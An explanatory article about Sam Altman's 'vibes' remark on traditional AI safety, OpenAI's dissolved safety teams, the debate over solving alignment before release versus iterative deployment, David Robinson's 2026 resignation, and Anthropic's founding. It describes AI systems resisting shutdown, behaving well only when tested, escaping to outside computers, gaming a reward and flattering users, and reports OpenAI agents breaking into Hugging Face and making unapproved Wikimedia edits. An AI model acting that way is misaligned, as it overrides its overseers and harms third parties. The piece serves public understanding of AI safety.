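# Sam Altman's "vibes" remark and why safety researchers left OpenAI

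## What Altman said and where he said it

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a long profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman told its two reporters that his "vibes" "don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff". *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, a news item in The Decoder, quotes him in these words and presents the remark as the reason so many safety researchers had quit the company. Altman did not define "traditional" AI safety. The phrase most naturally refers to the view that loss of control over very capable AI is the central danger, and that the problem should be solved before anyone builds such systems.

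### OpenAI and its founding promise

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In May of that year Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan project" for AI, with Google as the rival to beat. Andrew Marantz, who co-wrote the profile, tells the story in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a 2026 radio interview of both writers by the magazine's editor, David Remnick. The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. The founders argued that such a system could be extremely dangerous and that a profit-seeking company should not control it.

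Their fear rested on the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A system far more capable than people could be deadly without being malicious if its goals were wrong. Altman argued in a 2015 blog post, which the profile quotes, that a superhuman machine might not "care about us much either way" and might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. Researchers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2023 Altman signed a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the journalist Casey Newton recalls in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

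OpenAI's founders vowed not to put speed ahead of safety and wrote a duty to benefit humanity into the articles of incorporation, according to passages of the profile quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The promise helped with hiring. Marantz says the scientists most able to build advanced AI were among the people most frightened of it, so Altman, by many accounts, told them he was as scared as they were. Programmers took large pay cuts to join, and Ilya Sutskever, later the company's chief scientist, turned down $6 million a year at Google.

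According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), OpenAI prioritized speed after releasing ChatGPT in late 2022 and soon "barely resembled" the original nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganized as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of the company. All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. By the time the profile came out, OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, was still losing money as far as Marantz could tell, and planned to go public within the year.

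Altman, who is not a scientist, has led the company through most of this. Marantz credits him with bringing researchers and investors together, and with an unusual sales pitch. While other technology executives dismissed regulators, Altman asked for regulation on the ground that his product might kill everyone. He had also recruited safety-minded people by telling them he shared their outlook. This history is why his casual remark about vibes got so much attention.

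### The profile

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", went online on 6 April 2026. It runs to 16,000 words, according to the notes to a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The two reporters worked on it for more than a year and spoke with over a hundred people who know or have worked with Altman. Remnick said they also talked to Altman himself six times, while Farrow said it was more than a dozen by the end of the fact check.

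They also had documents. Tech Brew's same-day summary of the article lists secret memos that Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever's material included about seventy pages of messages from Slack, OpenAI's internal chat system. He had gathered them to persuade the board to remove Altman. The board did so in November 2023, but Altman returned within days.

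Most of the article concerns that episode and the question in its title. Farrow and Marantz describe "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), but they found no single damning document. They also record Altman's denials and lapses of memory. Some of the evidence comes from Sutskever and Amodei, who have a stake in the matter because both went on to start rival companies. But the reporters did not print rivals' claims unchecked. Farrow says they spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life, which competitors were pushing hard, and found no evidence for them.

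The remark is one sentence in the article. Altman disputes other quotations in the article or says he cannot recall them, but neither Zvi nor Tech Brew mentions any such objection to this one.

### Two wordings and one passage

The sentence circulates in two versions. The Decoder quotes Altman as saying that his vibes "don't really fit with a lot of this", while Zvi and Tech Brew have "don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff". Tech Brew published the "don't match" wording on the day the article appeared. None of the three mentions a correction or a change to the magazine's text that would explain the difference. The difference barely changes the meaning. "Don't really fit" is slightly softer, but in both versions Altman objects to "a lot of" traditional AI safety, not all of it, and puts the objection in terms of vibes.

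Zvi gives the fullest account of the context of Altman's remark, which comes just after a passage on safety work that OpenAI had ended. The company had dissolved its superalignment team, set up in 2023 to align AI far more capable than people, and then a second team working on readiness for AGI. It had also stopped mentioning safety among its "most significant activities" on a tax form. Farrow and Marantz add that Altman insisted these matters were still a priority for him, but grew vague when they pressed him for specifics. "We still will run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects," he told them.

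In the exchange that follows, the reporters asked to interview OpenAI researchers who work on existential safety, and they explained the term with an old phrase of Altman's about "lights-out for all of us". A company representative, not Altman, responded. The representative seemed confused, asked what they meant, and said, "That's not, like, a thing."

People writing about the profile's safety passages have quoted that answer almost as often as the "vibes" remark. Zvi, a critic of OpenAI's management, concedes that "existential safety" is not a standard term, though he thinks a spokesperson should know what it means. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied that the alignment team still exists. roon, who is a member of the team, says it is among the company's largest research programs and those with the most computing power. The exchange is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI's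 researchers do, but it does suggest that the people who speak for the company no longer readily recognized the vocabulary it used at its founding.

In this passage, as Zvi quotes it, Altman talks about which projects OpenAI runs and will keep running, not about people leaving. Tech Brew doesn't connect the remark with departures either. It quotes the line after a paragraph on the safeguards OpenAI had lost, such as a board independent enough to dismiss its chief executive. The Decoder wrote that Altman "explains why so many safety researchers have left", under a headline that attributed the whole brain drain to his vibes. Neither Zvi nor Tech Brew gives the question Altman was answering, so he may have been asked about departures. On the available evidence, though, The Decoder made the causal claim, not Altman.

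The inference is still reasonable. A company that breaks up its safety teams will probably lose some of their members, and a chief executive who feels little affinity with those people may be quicker to break up the teams. But The Decoder extends the inference to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020, more than five years before the remark. The profile's account of that split is mostly about broken assurances and mutual accusations.

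It is also unclear how much weight to give an offhand answer from Altman. When the reporters asked him whether running an AI company calls for unusual integrity, he said in conversation only that many businesses can have a huge impact on society, good and bad. He later sent a written statement saying that running an AI company does call for it, and that he feels the responsibility every day. Neither Zvi nor Tech Brew quotes a similar revision of his vibes remark.

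### Reception and Altman's reply

Early readers argued mainly about Altman's honesty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized Altman for years, wrote that the reporting vindicated his warnings and made the case "significantly more strongly". He also asked, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, whether one man alone should decide if a dangerous model is fit for release. Zvi thought the article was mostly fair, but said it belongs to a "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and includes some points the reporters could have cut.

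The sharpest response to the safety passage came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field Altman was presumably describing. On the day the profile appeared, OpenAI also released policy proposals that mention possible "loss of alignment or control" over powerful systems. Soares welcomed the admission but wrote that telling reporters one is concerned about extinction is not an adequate response to the risk, especially while OpenAI's own people were telling them it was not a thing.

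Others thought the article was unfair or stale. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, disputed its account of how Altman left the incubator, but Zvi thought Graham was denying something the article had not said. In *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, the blogger Manton (2026) found "very little new" in the article and complained that it used the real news as a backdrop to a story about Altman and his firing. Manton drafted this criticism, dropped it, and published it only after an attack on Altman's home.

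That attack came early on Friday, 10 April, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the house. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. Altman published his main public reply to the profile, a blog post, that afternoon. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the post at length. Altman called the profile "incendiary" and recalled that someone had warned him it made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI. He wrote that he had brushed the warning aside and now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

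NonZero Newsletter read this as suggesting that the article had helped cause the attack. Little evidence supports this. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) cites a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that the 20-year-old whom police arrested had recently written about fears that AI would lead to human extinction. Those fears were widespread long before April, and Altman had helped to spread them.

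In the post, Altman apologized to people he had hurt. He wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", which had caused "great pain for me and OpenAI", or of how he had handled the conflict with the previous board. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he compared the industry's power struggles to the "Ring of Power". He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are "justified" and that the industry has to get safety right, which is much closer to the traditional view than anything he had told Farrow and Marantz about his vibes. The passages that TheWrap and Platformer quote do not discuss the remark, the dissolved teams or the researchers who left.

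Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, was unconvinced by the post's call to "de-escalate the rhetoric". He wrote that Altman had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms and that the public had started to believe him. He also contrasted Altman's praise for democratic control with OpenAI's lobbying against AI safety legislation in California and for weaker rules in Europe.

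### Three ways to take the remark

Altman did not explain the remark, so readers have to interpret it themselves. He may have meant that he does not get on with these people or their way of talking. The word "vibes" fits that reading, and so does an older comment of his. In a January 2023 interview, he said that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. The comment is a dig at those thinkers, but in the same interview he said he would like to see much more alignment work, so his dislike of them does not by itself imply neglect of the work.

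Altman's reports about his own attitudes need some care, given what the profile says of him. Farrow sums him up as someone who "very often wants what you want in this moment". If so, a declaration of sympathy from him is weak evidence that he feels it. But this remark was hardly what two reporters asking about abandoned safety work hoped to hear, and he gained nothing obvious by saying it, which is a reason to think he meant it.

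The remark could also be an admission that OpenAI now gives this kind of work a lower priority. Altman immediately denied that, but he then weakened "safety projects" to "safety-adjacent" ones, and his company had just closed two teams. Farrow adds that safety has "fallen out of favor" in Silicon Valley and in Washington to a great extent, and that Altman's changes of position track a wider change. If that is right, his personal feelings matter less than the incentives around him. In *The New Republic* that October, Kate Aronoff made the related complaint that talk about technology executives' opinions and moral character is useful to them because it replaces talk about regulating their companies (Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*). Farrow told Katie Couric that the story is not just about one executive (Katie Couric Media, *Ronan Farrow on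 Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*). The setting of the remark supports the priorities reading better than the other two, though only OpenAI's spending and staffing could confirm it.

Altman may instead have been stating a disagreement about method. "Traditional" implies that there is a newer way to do the job, and OpenAI has one. It releases systems in steps and fixes the problems that appear in use, which is called iterative deployment. Its alignment researchers similarly work on models that exist now. Roon says their projects include looking for deceptive behavior, getting models to confess to misconduct, and supervising the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Zvi calls most of this "mundane alignment," which he thinks is worth doing but won't lead to a way to control a system much smarter than its makers. Roon replies that the original superalignment team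 was doing the same sort of work. This is a real technical dispute, and someone could agree with Altman without being careless about safety.

Altman did not argue for that side when he had the chance. Remnick suggested in the radio interview that research might have made Altman less alarmed over the years. "He might, but he didn't," Marantz replied. Marantz said that Altman instead redefines the alignment problem so that it resembles the annoyance of an Instagram feed that tempts people to waste time. The Decoder quotes Altman's defense of his changing positions: some people want a leader who never changes his mind, and his is a field where "things change extremely quickly". That may well be true, but he did not say what he learned about alignment that the traditional school got wrong. He and OpenAI have explained their disagreement over method in more detail elsewhere, in what they have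 said about when a system is safe enough to release.

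## The dispute over method: solving safety before release or learning from release

The most charitable reading of Altman's remark is that he was disagreeing with a school of thought about how to make AI safe. Traditional safety researchers want developers to solve alignment before release, while OpenAI relies on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from each release. Both sides accept that advanced AI could do enormous harm. They disagree mostly about whether the early failures will be mild enough to learn from.

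### The case for solving alignment first

The traditional argument begins with how developers train modern AI. They reward outputs that score well on some measure rather than writing the system's goals into it line by line, and the system may learn to pursue the measure instead of what they wanted. OpenAI published a harmless example in 2016. Its researchers had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players.

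Anyone watching could have switched that program off, but a far more capable system might try to prevent this. It will probably fail at whatever it is trying to do if someone shuts it down or changes its goals, so it has a reason to avoid both, even if it doesn't hate people or fear death. It might also hide its resistance. If it could recognize a test, it might behave well until the test was over, and the developers would then learn very little from its good results.

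There may also be no second chance. Engineers usually learn from accidents. When a bridge collapses, investigators work out why, and the next bridge is better. But an AI that escaped human control could copy itself to computers its makers can't reach, or acquire so much money and influence that nobody could safely remove it. If it were also better than people at planning, the first serious failure might be permanent.

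People who accept these steps conclude that developers must solve alignment before such a system exists. According to Lawfare, OpenAI once gave its superalignment team that task.

The dispute is about building a system as well as releasing it, because a model could escape from a company's own computers during training or testing, before release. For years the public argument over OpenAI was mostly about product launches, so this distinction rarely came up, but it became important in 2026.

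A weakness of the argument is that it asks researchers to solve a problem in systems that don't exist yet. They have to work from theory and weaker models, and they can't fully check a solution until they rely on it. OpenAI's position is roughly that the danger is real, but it doubts that anybody can remove it in advance.

### The case for learning from release

OpenAI set out its reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025. The company used to think that AGI would arrive as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. Developers could then only practice for the jump, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, each system is practice for the next, and "deployment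 aids rather than opposes safety".

One reason OpenAI gives is that real use exposes problems that theory and laboratory experiments miss. It says it does not assume it can predict every alignment problem from theoretical principles. It prefers to take small steps, testing before and after each release, rather than work backward from "hypothetical end states". A public product also has far more users than testers, and some of them make requests stranger than the testers could imagine.

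The approach also depends on weak systems doing only limited damage, so that their makers can learn from early mistakes before building stronger ones. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, is an example. Altman acknowledged that it had made the model "too sycophantic and annoying", according to a photo caption in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). Users noticed that the chatbot flattered them, and OpenAI could change it.

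Finally, gradual release gives society time to adapt. OpenAI considers the steady improvement of models an advantage for safety, because people can get used to each new ability and report its risks and benefits. If a laboratory kept its work secret until it had built AGI, schools, employers and governments would have to deal with all the changes at once.

The 2025 statement is more cautious than OpenAI's critics sometimes imply. The company lists misaligned AI among its main worries, along with deliberate misuse and disruption of society, and says such a system might undermine human control. It accepts that the worst outcomes include "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and it warns against assuming that current training methods will align future systems by default. When a model looks too risky, OpenAI says it may test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release things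 the AI has made rather than the AI itself. The company hopes to use its models' intelligence to help align systems smarter than people, but admits that this is "not yet proven".

OpenAI agrees with much of the traditional diagnosis. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi praised OpenAI's statement as a strong document given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

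### Whether failures stay small enough to learn from

Iterative deployment makes sense if developers notice each failure, survive it and can use it to predict the next one. Traditional safety researchers don't deny that most early failures will meet these conditions, but they worry about a later one that won't. A system might be good enough at deception to hide the problem, in which case developers would have learned the wrong lesson from the milder failures before it.

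OpenAI's answer is that progress is continuous. Even if it is, damage can increase suddenly while ability rises smoothly, and OpenAI could still face a failure it cannot undo. Suppose one model is slightly too weak to break out of its test environment and the next is just strong enough. Their abilities would be similar, but the weaker model would do no harm outside the laboratory, while the stronger one might do a great deal.

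Researchers also dispute how smooth progress will be. Some think general intelligence is a threshold. Once a system can work out for itself how to solve unfamiliar problems, they argue, it can also improve AI research and will quickly surpass people. Others reply that models have become steadily more general for years without this happening, and they expect AI to speed up research gradually. Even then, the step from an AI that doubles the pace of research to one that transforms the world could take a few months or twenty years. That difference is crucial for a company that needs to study each release before making the next.

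Competition shortens the time available for either method. Nolan reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, called the global race toward AGI a "very risky gamble" in January 2025. Someone who favors learning from release can still agree with Adler, because a company that feels obliged to launch its next model before it understands the last one misses much of what it could have learned.

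Some of the mistakes made so far have also been serious. In a WNYC Studios radio interview with David Remnick, Farrow and Marantz discussed lawsuits over suicides and murders that ChatGPT allegedly prompted, and Marantz connected the chatbot's flattery with users' psychosis. If the allegations are true, a defect that Altman had called annoying belongs to a group of defects that have led to deaths. Society can recover from such failures, which is all OpenAI's argument strictly requires, but the harm to the families who sued would still be severe.

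### Altman's statements from 2015 to 2025

Altman once made the traditional case himself. In a 2015 blog post on machine intelligence, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought the most likely scenario was the one the profile quotes, in which the machine is indifferent to people rather than hostile. He added that a machine pursuing almost any goal far enough could use resources that people now use.

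OpenAI's first well-known act of caution was motivated by fear of misuse, rather than loss of control. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing paragraphs, but held back the full version because malicious users might, for example, mass-produce fake news. The company released progressively larger versions and put out the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

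OpenAI's 2025 statement cites GPT-2 as an example of the old way of thinking, in which developers treat weak systems with outsized caution. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on that release and accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the caution was justified at the time and "100% consistent" with the company's current practice of iterative deployment. The staged release supports him, since OpenAI released a small model, watched how people used it and then released a bigger one.

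Brundage's more serious complaint was about the burden of proof. According to Fortune, he thought the new statement biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence that it was immediately dangerous. Parts of the text fit his reading. When OpenAI imagines a model whose risks outweigh its benefits, it first promises to work hard on the risks "so that the benefits of the model can be realized". But it also says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialized. The statement leaves open which principle would take priority if a launch date were close. That matters more in practice than whether the concern over GPT-2 was justified, because the strongest evidence of a new danger will often appear only after release.

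By January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Altman's tone had changed. In the interview that month in which he took a dig at "traditional AI safety thinkers", he said that it's "not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He was more worried in the short term that someone would misuse a powerful system by accident. He also outlined a technical argument that work on making AI more capable had helped make it safer, and vice versa.

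Altman's joke about evil AI is a poor answer to the traditional argument, which doesn't depend on malice. He knew this, because he had written in 2015 that an AI could kill everyone without any malice. He may have been thinking of writing about AI risk that leans on analogies with scheming humans. His point about capabilities is better, since models that understand instructions are easier to steer. But traditional researchers mostly want to know how safe a system will be once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Early models were never going to take over the world, however badly anyone aligned them, so a smarter and more obedient chatbot is limited evidence about systems that might.

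His phrase "lights out for all of us" comes from the same interview, in which he said it was almost impossible to overstate the importance of alignment work. In 2023 he also told Congress that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", in testimony that WNYC Studios replayed. It is therefore hard to argue that Altman had stopped believing in the danger by then. He had rejected a style of thinking about it but kept much of the conclusion.

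"The Gentle Singularity", an essay Altman published in June 2025, is much more optimistic. He wrote that humanity had passed the event horizon, the point of no return around a black hole, and that the takeoff towards superintelligence had begun. He expected huge gains in science and living standards. He presented alignment as a task to complete, and used social media to illustrate the problem. He explained that feed algorithms are very good at working out what will keep someone scrolling now, and that they override what that person wants in the long run.

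Marantz seems to have had this comparison in mind when he accused Altman of redefining the problem. The charge is partly fair. A feed illustrates the traditional starting point well because it is a system optimizing for the wrong measure. But a feed doesn't resist correction, and its owners can switch it off. A reader who learned about alignment only from that example would not guess that Altman once associated the problem with human extinction.

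Marantz doesn't mention that in the essay Altman put solving alignment first and making superintelligence cheap and widely available second. That is the traditional order, and it counts in Altman's favor. But he didn't say how anyone would know that alignment had been solved, or what OpenAI would do if competitors skipped that step.

Altman's defense is that his field changes fast and he has changed with it. Farrow, who relayed this defense on the radio, said Altman made it "not totally unfairly," according to WNYC Studios' transcript. OpenAI's 2025 statement gives the defense some support. Someone who in 2015 expected AI to advance in a sudden jump, and then watched it improve gradually for ten years, could reasonably move towards learning from release.

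But a new view about method doesn't explain everything Altman changed. Former Biden administration officials told Farrow and Marantz that Altman used to urge the White House to regulate AI more heavily. Farrow now describes him as close to a "no regulation guy", although he thinks Altman would dispute the label. The case for iterative deployment doesn't support that change. It relies on society having time to adapt, which would, if anything, give governments more to do. Commercial pressure and a new administration in Washington explain the change more easily than anything researchers learned about alignment. More recently, in September 2026, Altman moved the other way and backed a call for the industry to slow down.

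### David Robinson's resignation

The most direct attack on OpenAI's method from one of its own staff came on 3 October 2026, when David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the company's safety team, resigned with an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He therefore had direct experience of iterative deployment, and his job had been to explain to the public why each new release was safe enough.

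He had also been there for three and a half years, which he said made him one of the company's longest-serving people. So he must have joined in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Unlike the early recruits, he had not joined a small nonprofit that promised to put safety ahead of speed.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which he said the company calls iterative deployment. He argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the scale of the failures is growing as systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes both passages from TechCrunch. His argument is a version of the traditional worry that doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability.

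His evidence was that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More cases of unauthorized activity were still coming to light. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says that agents it believes OpenAI operated made unapproved edits to its sites and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for other unintended activity.

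These incidents can support either side. As far as anyone has reported, they were recoverable, and OpenAI is changing its practices because of them, much as its theory predicts. But a developer can only learn from failures it knows about, and OpenAI had to search a vast archive to discover what its agents had done. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Robinson and Constantin, 2026) also describes at least some of this as happening during testing, so holding back a product launch would not have prevented it. If models can cause trouble on outside computers before release, a company has to make them safe earlier than the phrase "iterative deployment" suggests.

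Robinson wants AI companies to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with backups for every safeguard and unhurried planning, so that an ordinary human mistake does no great harm. Constantin reports that, in Robinson's view, people in other industries already know how to work this way and AI companies do not. Robinson did not propose that everyone stop until theorists had solved alignment.

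In its 2025 statement, OpenAI says it borrows the idea of layered defenses from aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars. All the layers would have to fail before an accident could happen. But Robinson wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had made airplanes fly safely or kept a reactor from melting down. He can't have met everybody, but he led the launch safety reports, so he ought to have met such people if they had much say over launches.

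The comparison has limits. Aviation became as safe as it is partly through the study of crashes, so it is also a success for trial and error. Nuclear engineers understand in detail how a reactor can fail, and they know which temperature and pressure readings are dangerous. For AI, Robinson himself says that the industry's measures of how well it matches human values are "coarse". A laboratory could therefore copy every procedure of a nuclear plant and still not know which readings should cause alarm. Layers of defense also help most when they fail independently, and a capable model trying to escape might find one weakness that defeats several of them. Still, more backup safeguards and slower planning would make many ordinary mistakes less likely, including the kind that lets a test model onto the open internet.

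He was less interested in particular rules than in how people at AI companies work. "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," he wrote, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He blamed the rush from one launch to the next. He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he said that he and his colleagues were so busy that they seldom had the chance even to consider them. This damages OpenAI's case in particular, because a company that plans to learn from its releases needs people with time to think about them.

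Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside. A week later he repeated to NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. His complaints are about speed, staffing and expertise. In the passages that news reports quote, he doesn't attribute these problems to Altman's personal attitude to safety people. TechCrunch reported no link between his resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers at about the same time.

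OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to do tasks responsibly as well as complete them, and working more with outside evaluators. He said it was also improving its live monitoring to catch worrying behavior earlier in training. Pusateri added that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it would pause training or hold back models when it needed to slow down. These statements, which Bot Mutiny reproduces, address the part of the essay about rogue agents, but not Robinson's points about who works at OpenAI and how fast they have to work.

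Pusateri's promise about capability nevertheless departs considerably from OpenAI's 2025 position, which was that the company learns to control systems by putting them to use. It now said that control must keep up with capability while a model is still in training, which is close to what traditional safety researchers had asked for. OpenAI would still decide for itself what it can safely manage, and Robinson's account of the sprint between launches is a reason to want someone else to check.

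## Distrust of Altman: the founding of Anthropic and the 2023 board dispute

Robinson objected to the way OpenAI works and said little about Altman. Two earlier groups complained mainly about Altman himself. One left in 2020 and founded Anthropic, and the other was the board that dismissed him in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. Their accounts of what went wrong mostly describe assurances from him that they say were false, although both groups also cared about safety and some of their members held views that he would presumably call traditional.

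### The Microsoft deal of 2019

OpenAI's charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, contains an unusual promise known as the merge-and-assist clause. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The clause was meant to prevent a race in which the leading developers skimp on safety for fear that a rival will finish first.

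In 2019 OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who became OpenAI's vice president of research, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this clause at the top. Altman agreed to that demand, according to the passages of the profile that Zvi quotes. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered an added provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm it. OpenAI announced the deal on 22 July.

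Altman told the reporters that he doesn't remember this confrontation. That is not quite a denial, and it concerns only the conversation. The provision is easier to check because it would be in the contract, and Tech Brew reports Microsoft's veto without mentioning any dispute about it.

Amodei's figure of eighty percent is more debatable. The charter promised assistance, which need not mean a merger. OpenAI could in principle have stopped its own project and lent its researchers and computers to a rival while the companies stayed separate. But a large investor would hardly have welcomed that either, and a merger would have been the hardest form of help to reverse.

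Altman may not have meant to deceive anyone. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman "often believes what he is saying in the moment", and that Altman's own explanation, an aversion to conflict, is very likely real. A man who hates conflict might say yes to both a worried research leader and a rich investor, and hope he never has to break either promise. Even so, Altman's agreement to the first demand on the list gave Amodei little assurance.

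OpenAI has never invoked the clause. Farrow and Marantz point out that the charter might arguably have required the company to stop competing in June 2025, when Altman announced that "the takeoff has started."

Another dispute concerned the "capped profit" company that Altman announced soon after becoming chief executive. The nonprofit would own the company, and investors' returns would be limited. Holden Karnofsky, a board member and Amodei's brother-in-law, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record that he voted against it, but the official minutes record an abstention, apparently entered without his consent after a lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might lead to an investigation. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining and gave the reporters the minutes, but the minutes can't settle the question because their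 accuracy is what is disputed.

### The accusation of plotting

Amodei's notes describe increasingly tense encounters over the following months. In one, Altman summoned him and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela "lost it", according to the notes, and fetched the executive, who denied saying this. A person briefed on the exchange said that Altman then denied making the claim, and that Daniela answered, "You just said that."

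Altman says this is not quite how he remembers it, and that he accused the pair only of "political behavior". Farrow gave a version between these two on the radio, saying Altman accused them of being overly political and working against him.

In a later memo to the board, Sutskever wrote that Altman set colleagues against each other, and gave as one example Amodei against Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he didn't know Amodei's conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

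So Amodei was a worried researcher who was also competing for power, and Altman had some reason to feel challenged. But Sutskever, who opposed Amodei in that quarrel, also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing the conditions. Sutskever and Amodei were never close friends and disagreed about who should run research, yet both concluded that they couldn't get a straight answer from Altman.

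### The people who left

Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and launched Anthropic in 2021. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes the founders as "a group of seven ex-OpenAI leaders".

Dario Amodei had led the project that produced GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. Daniela Amodei worked in safety and policy, and Jack Clark was policy director. Chris Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, which he had founded as a field. The other three people usually listed as Anthropic's founders are Tom Brown, a lead engineer on GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had studied how models improve as they grow.

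The Decoder's phrase "former OpenAI safety researchers" fits some of these people better than others, since several had built the most capable language models of their time. Amodei argues that this was safety work too. He says that he and his future co-founders had developed a way to control models better by training them on people's judgments of their answers. The method didn't work on the small models they had, so they needed bigger ones, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 began as a byproduct. Amodei now sells large models, so this account suits his commercial interests. It is also close to Altman's argument in January 2023 that work on capability and work on safety help each other.

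### What Anthropic's founders say about leaving

Amodei's explanation has become harsher with time. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he said that a group within OpenAI believed more strongly than most people there that training models with more computing power would keep improving them. The group also believed more strongly that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so somebody had to work on alignment as well.

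Amodei went further in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the first belief, but his group didn't feel that they were "taking these things seriously" when it came to building the technology safely. He declined to give the reasons in detail. NDTV quotes a gentler version, in which he advises people to pursue their own vision rather than argue with someone else's. Even there, he said he doubted that OpenAI was seriously committed to doing AI "the right way", which suggests more than a clash of outlook between people who wanted different companies.

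The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* reports that by 2025 Amodei was saying he left because he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. He had led work on GPT-3, but people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. He said that working for someone who is "not an honest person" means contributing to something bad.

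Amodei's clearest statement is in Bloomberg's *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), a June interview with Emily Chang. He said there are many valid disagreements about safety and he had some with OpenAI, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He added that people at Anthropic disagree with him and with each other. He said it was hard to stay at OpenAI because he felt the people he worked for were dishonest and did not have the values they claimed to have.

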